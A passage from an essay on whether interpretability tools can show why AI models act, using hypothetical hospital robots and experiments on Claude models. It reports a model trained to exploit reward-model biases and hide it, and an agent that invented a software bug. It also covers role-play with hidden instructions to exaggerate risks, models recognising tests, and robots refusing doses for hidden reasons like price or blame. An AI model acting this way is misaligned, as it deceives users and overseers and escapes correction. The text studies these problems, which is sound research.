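A modest effect from suppressing a model's representation of being tested is reassuring if the model behaves much the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But suppressing only some of the directions that represent a test will also produce a modest effect. A hospital would need to check that the robot no longer treated the test as a test, and it can't rely on the robot's written reasoning to check this.

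### Changing moral conduct from inside

Gurnee and colleagues tried something like Hall and colleagues' clipboard trick on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, where there is no accepted right answer. They then wrote the opening of its reply, committing it to the option it had rejected. In 88 per cent of cases, the model went on to argue for that option.

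Immediately after the forced choice, however, the lens strongly showed the word "BUT" in capitals. The signal was much weaker when the forced opening matched the model's own preference or stated something false. Someone who read only the argument would have had no reason to suspect a conflict. The word did not visibly change what the model wrote, so it is evidence that the model represented an objection, but not that the objection had any effect.

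Another of their experiments tested whether moral concepts can influence conduct. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it questions such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's constitution. They didn't train it to behave honestly in the tasks themselves or ask for reflections in the tests that followed.

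In one test, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and invented one. In the other, it played roles such as a legal assistant with a hidden instruction to exaggerate risks so that clients would pay more. A language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers then removed the directions for words related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", and repeated both tests.

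| | Invented bug | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the words undid nearly all the improvement and had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on those concepts. The second test's result is less clear, because removing the words made the original model more dishonest too. The trained model's advantage was 0.33 before the removal and 0.25 afterwards, so about three quarters of it remained.

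The first result comes closer to showing that a model acted on a moral consideration than any score for moral essays does. The model admitted the invention in its summary more often because something connected with honesty was active. That could still have been the thought that an examiner wants an honest answer. The researchers also removed words about reflection, not only words about ethics, so the result doesn't isolate honesty.

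### What the labels rest on

The label on a probe or a feature is only as reliable as the examples used to choose it. On the ward where dangerous doses are always expensive, a probe built from past charts might track danger, price or both. If an engineer labelled it "danger" and then suppressed what it tracks, the robot might stop refusing, but she would get the same result with Robot A and Robot B, so she couldn't use this test to tell them apart.

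To tell danger from price, she needs charts on which a safe dose is expensive or a dangerous one is cheap. A behavioural experiment uses the same cases, so internal evidence doesn't remove the need for careful experiments on behaviour. But she can make up the charts, and nobody has to take a dose. Once she has separate labels for danger and price, she can apply them to a real night when both robots refuse, and suppress each in turn in a copy of the network. This might show that the two robots differ even though they behaved identically that night.

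Even a correct label may leave out how concepts relate. The lens might show "dangerous", "expensive" and "refuse" in both robots without showing which of the first two led to the third. Gurnee and colleagues say that their tool treats a model's thoughts as an unordered collection. It also works best for concepts with a one-word name, unlike "what an inquiry could later blame on me".

Coverage is a further problem. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their traces for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful traces captured a small fraction of what the model did. A search that finds no fault is therefore only slightly reassuring. Say an engineer thinks it equally likely that price influences the robot or that it doesn't, and that her tools would reveal the influence one time in four if it existed and would never report it wrongly. A search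 that finds nothing lowers the probability of a fault only from 50 to 43 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

In a more encouraging result, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in a similar model without the hidden aim. This is much like catching Robot B on a night when it behaves perfectly. But the researchers already knew the aim and which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to pick them out from a long list of ordinary words.

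Outside critics raise similar doubts about developers' reports. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised that it was being tested. It adds that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post argues that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

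### One refusal or a whole mind

Harnad would not be surprised that labels depend on behaviour. He stopped at T3, and did not require the right internal functions (T4), because he thought we could learn which internal details matter only from behaviour.

This objection is strong when the question is whether a model has a mind. Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings with global workspace theory, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, examine the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and the Anthropic team extended its work partly in response to their questions. But a workspace is a sign of experience only if the theory is right, and researchers tested it on people. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the findings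 don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

It is easier to find out why a robot refused to give a dose. If an engineer lowers the price as the network represents it, changes nothing else, and the robot then gives the dose, she has learnt that the price mattered. She still relies on behaviour, but only on whether the robot opened the cupboard, which nobody disputes.

Arnold and Scheutz objected that a total moral test leaves hidden how a machine's processing leads to its action. Interventions can reveal part of this. Unlike changing the price on a screen, they can also show how the price affected the refusal. The price might have raised the network's estimate of the risk, or it might have led to the refusal directly, without changing that estimate. In the first case, the robot's explanation would describe a risk that it really had represented, though for a bad reason. In the second,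 the robot would be using the risk as an excuse for a refusal that the price had caused directly.

Interventions may also help researchers detect influences that nobody thought of, such as the risk of blame in Robot C's case. Someone searching Robot C's features might happen upon "inquiry" and suppress it to see what changes. Her chance of finding it depends on how many of the robot's features her tools can detect.

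A trace also describes only one response to one input. The model that answered "Austin" used a chain of steps and a shortcut in parallel, but it might use only the shortcut on another question. A robot might likewise refuse one dose because of the danger and the next because of the price. The hospital would have to examine many refusals, and choosing which ones raises the problem of untested cases again.
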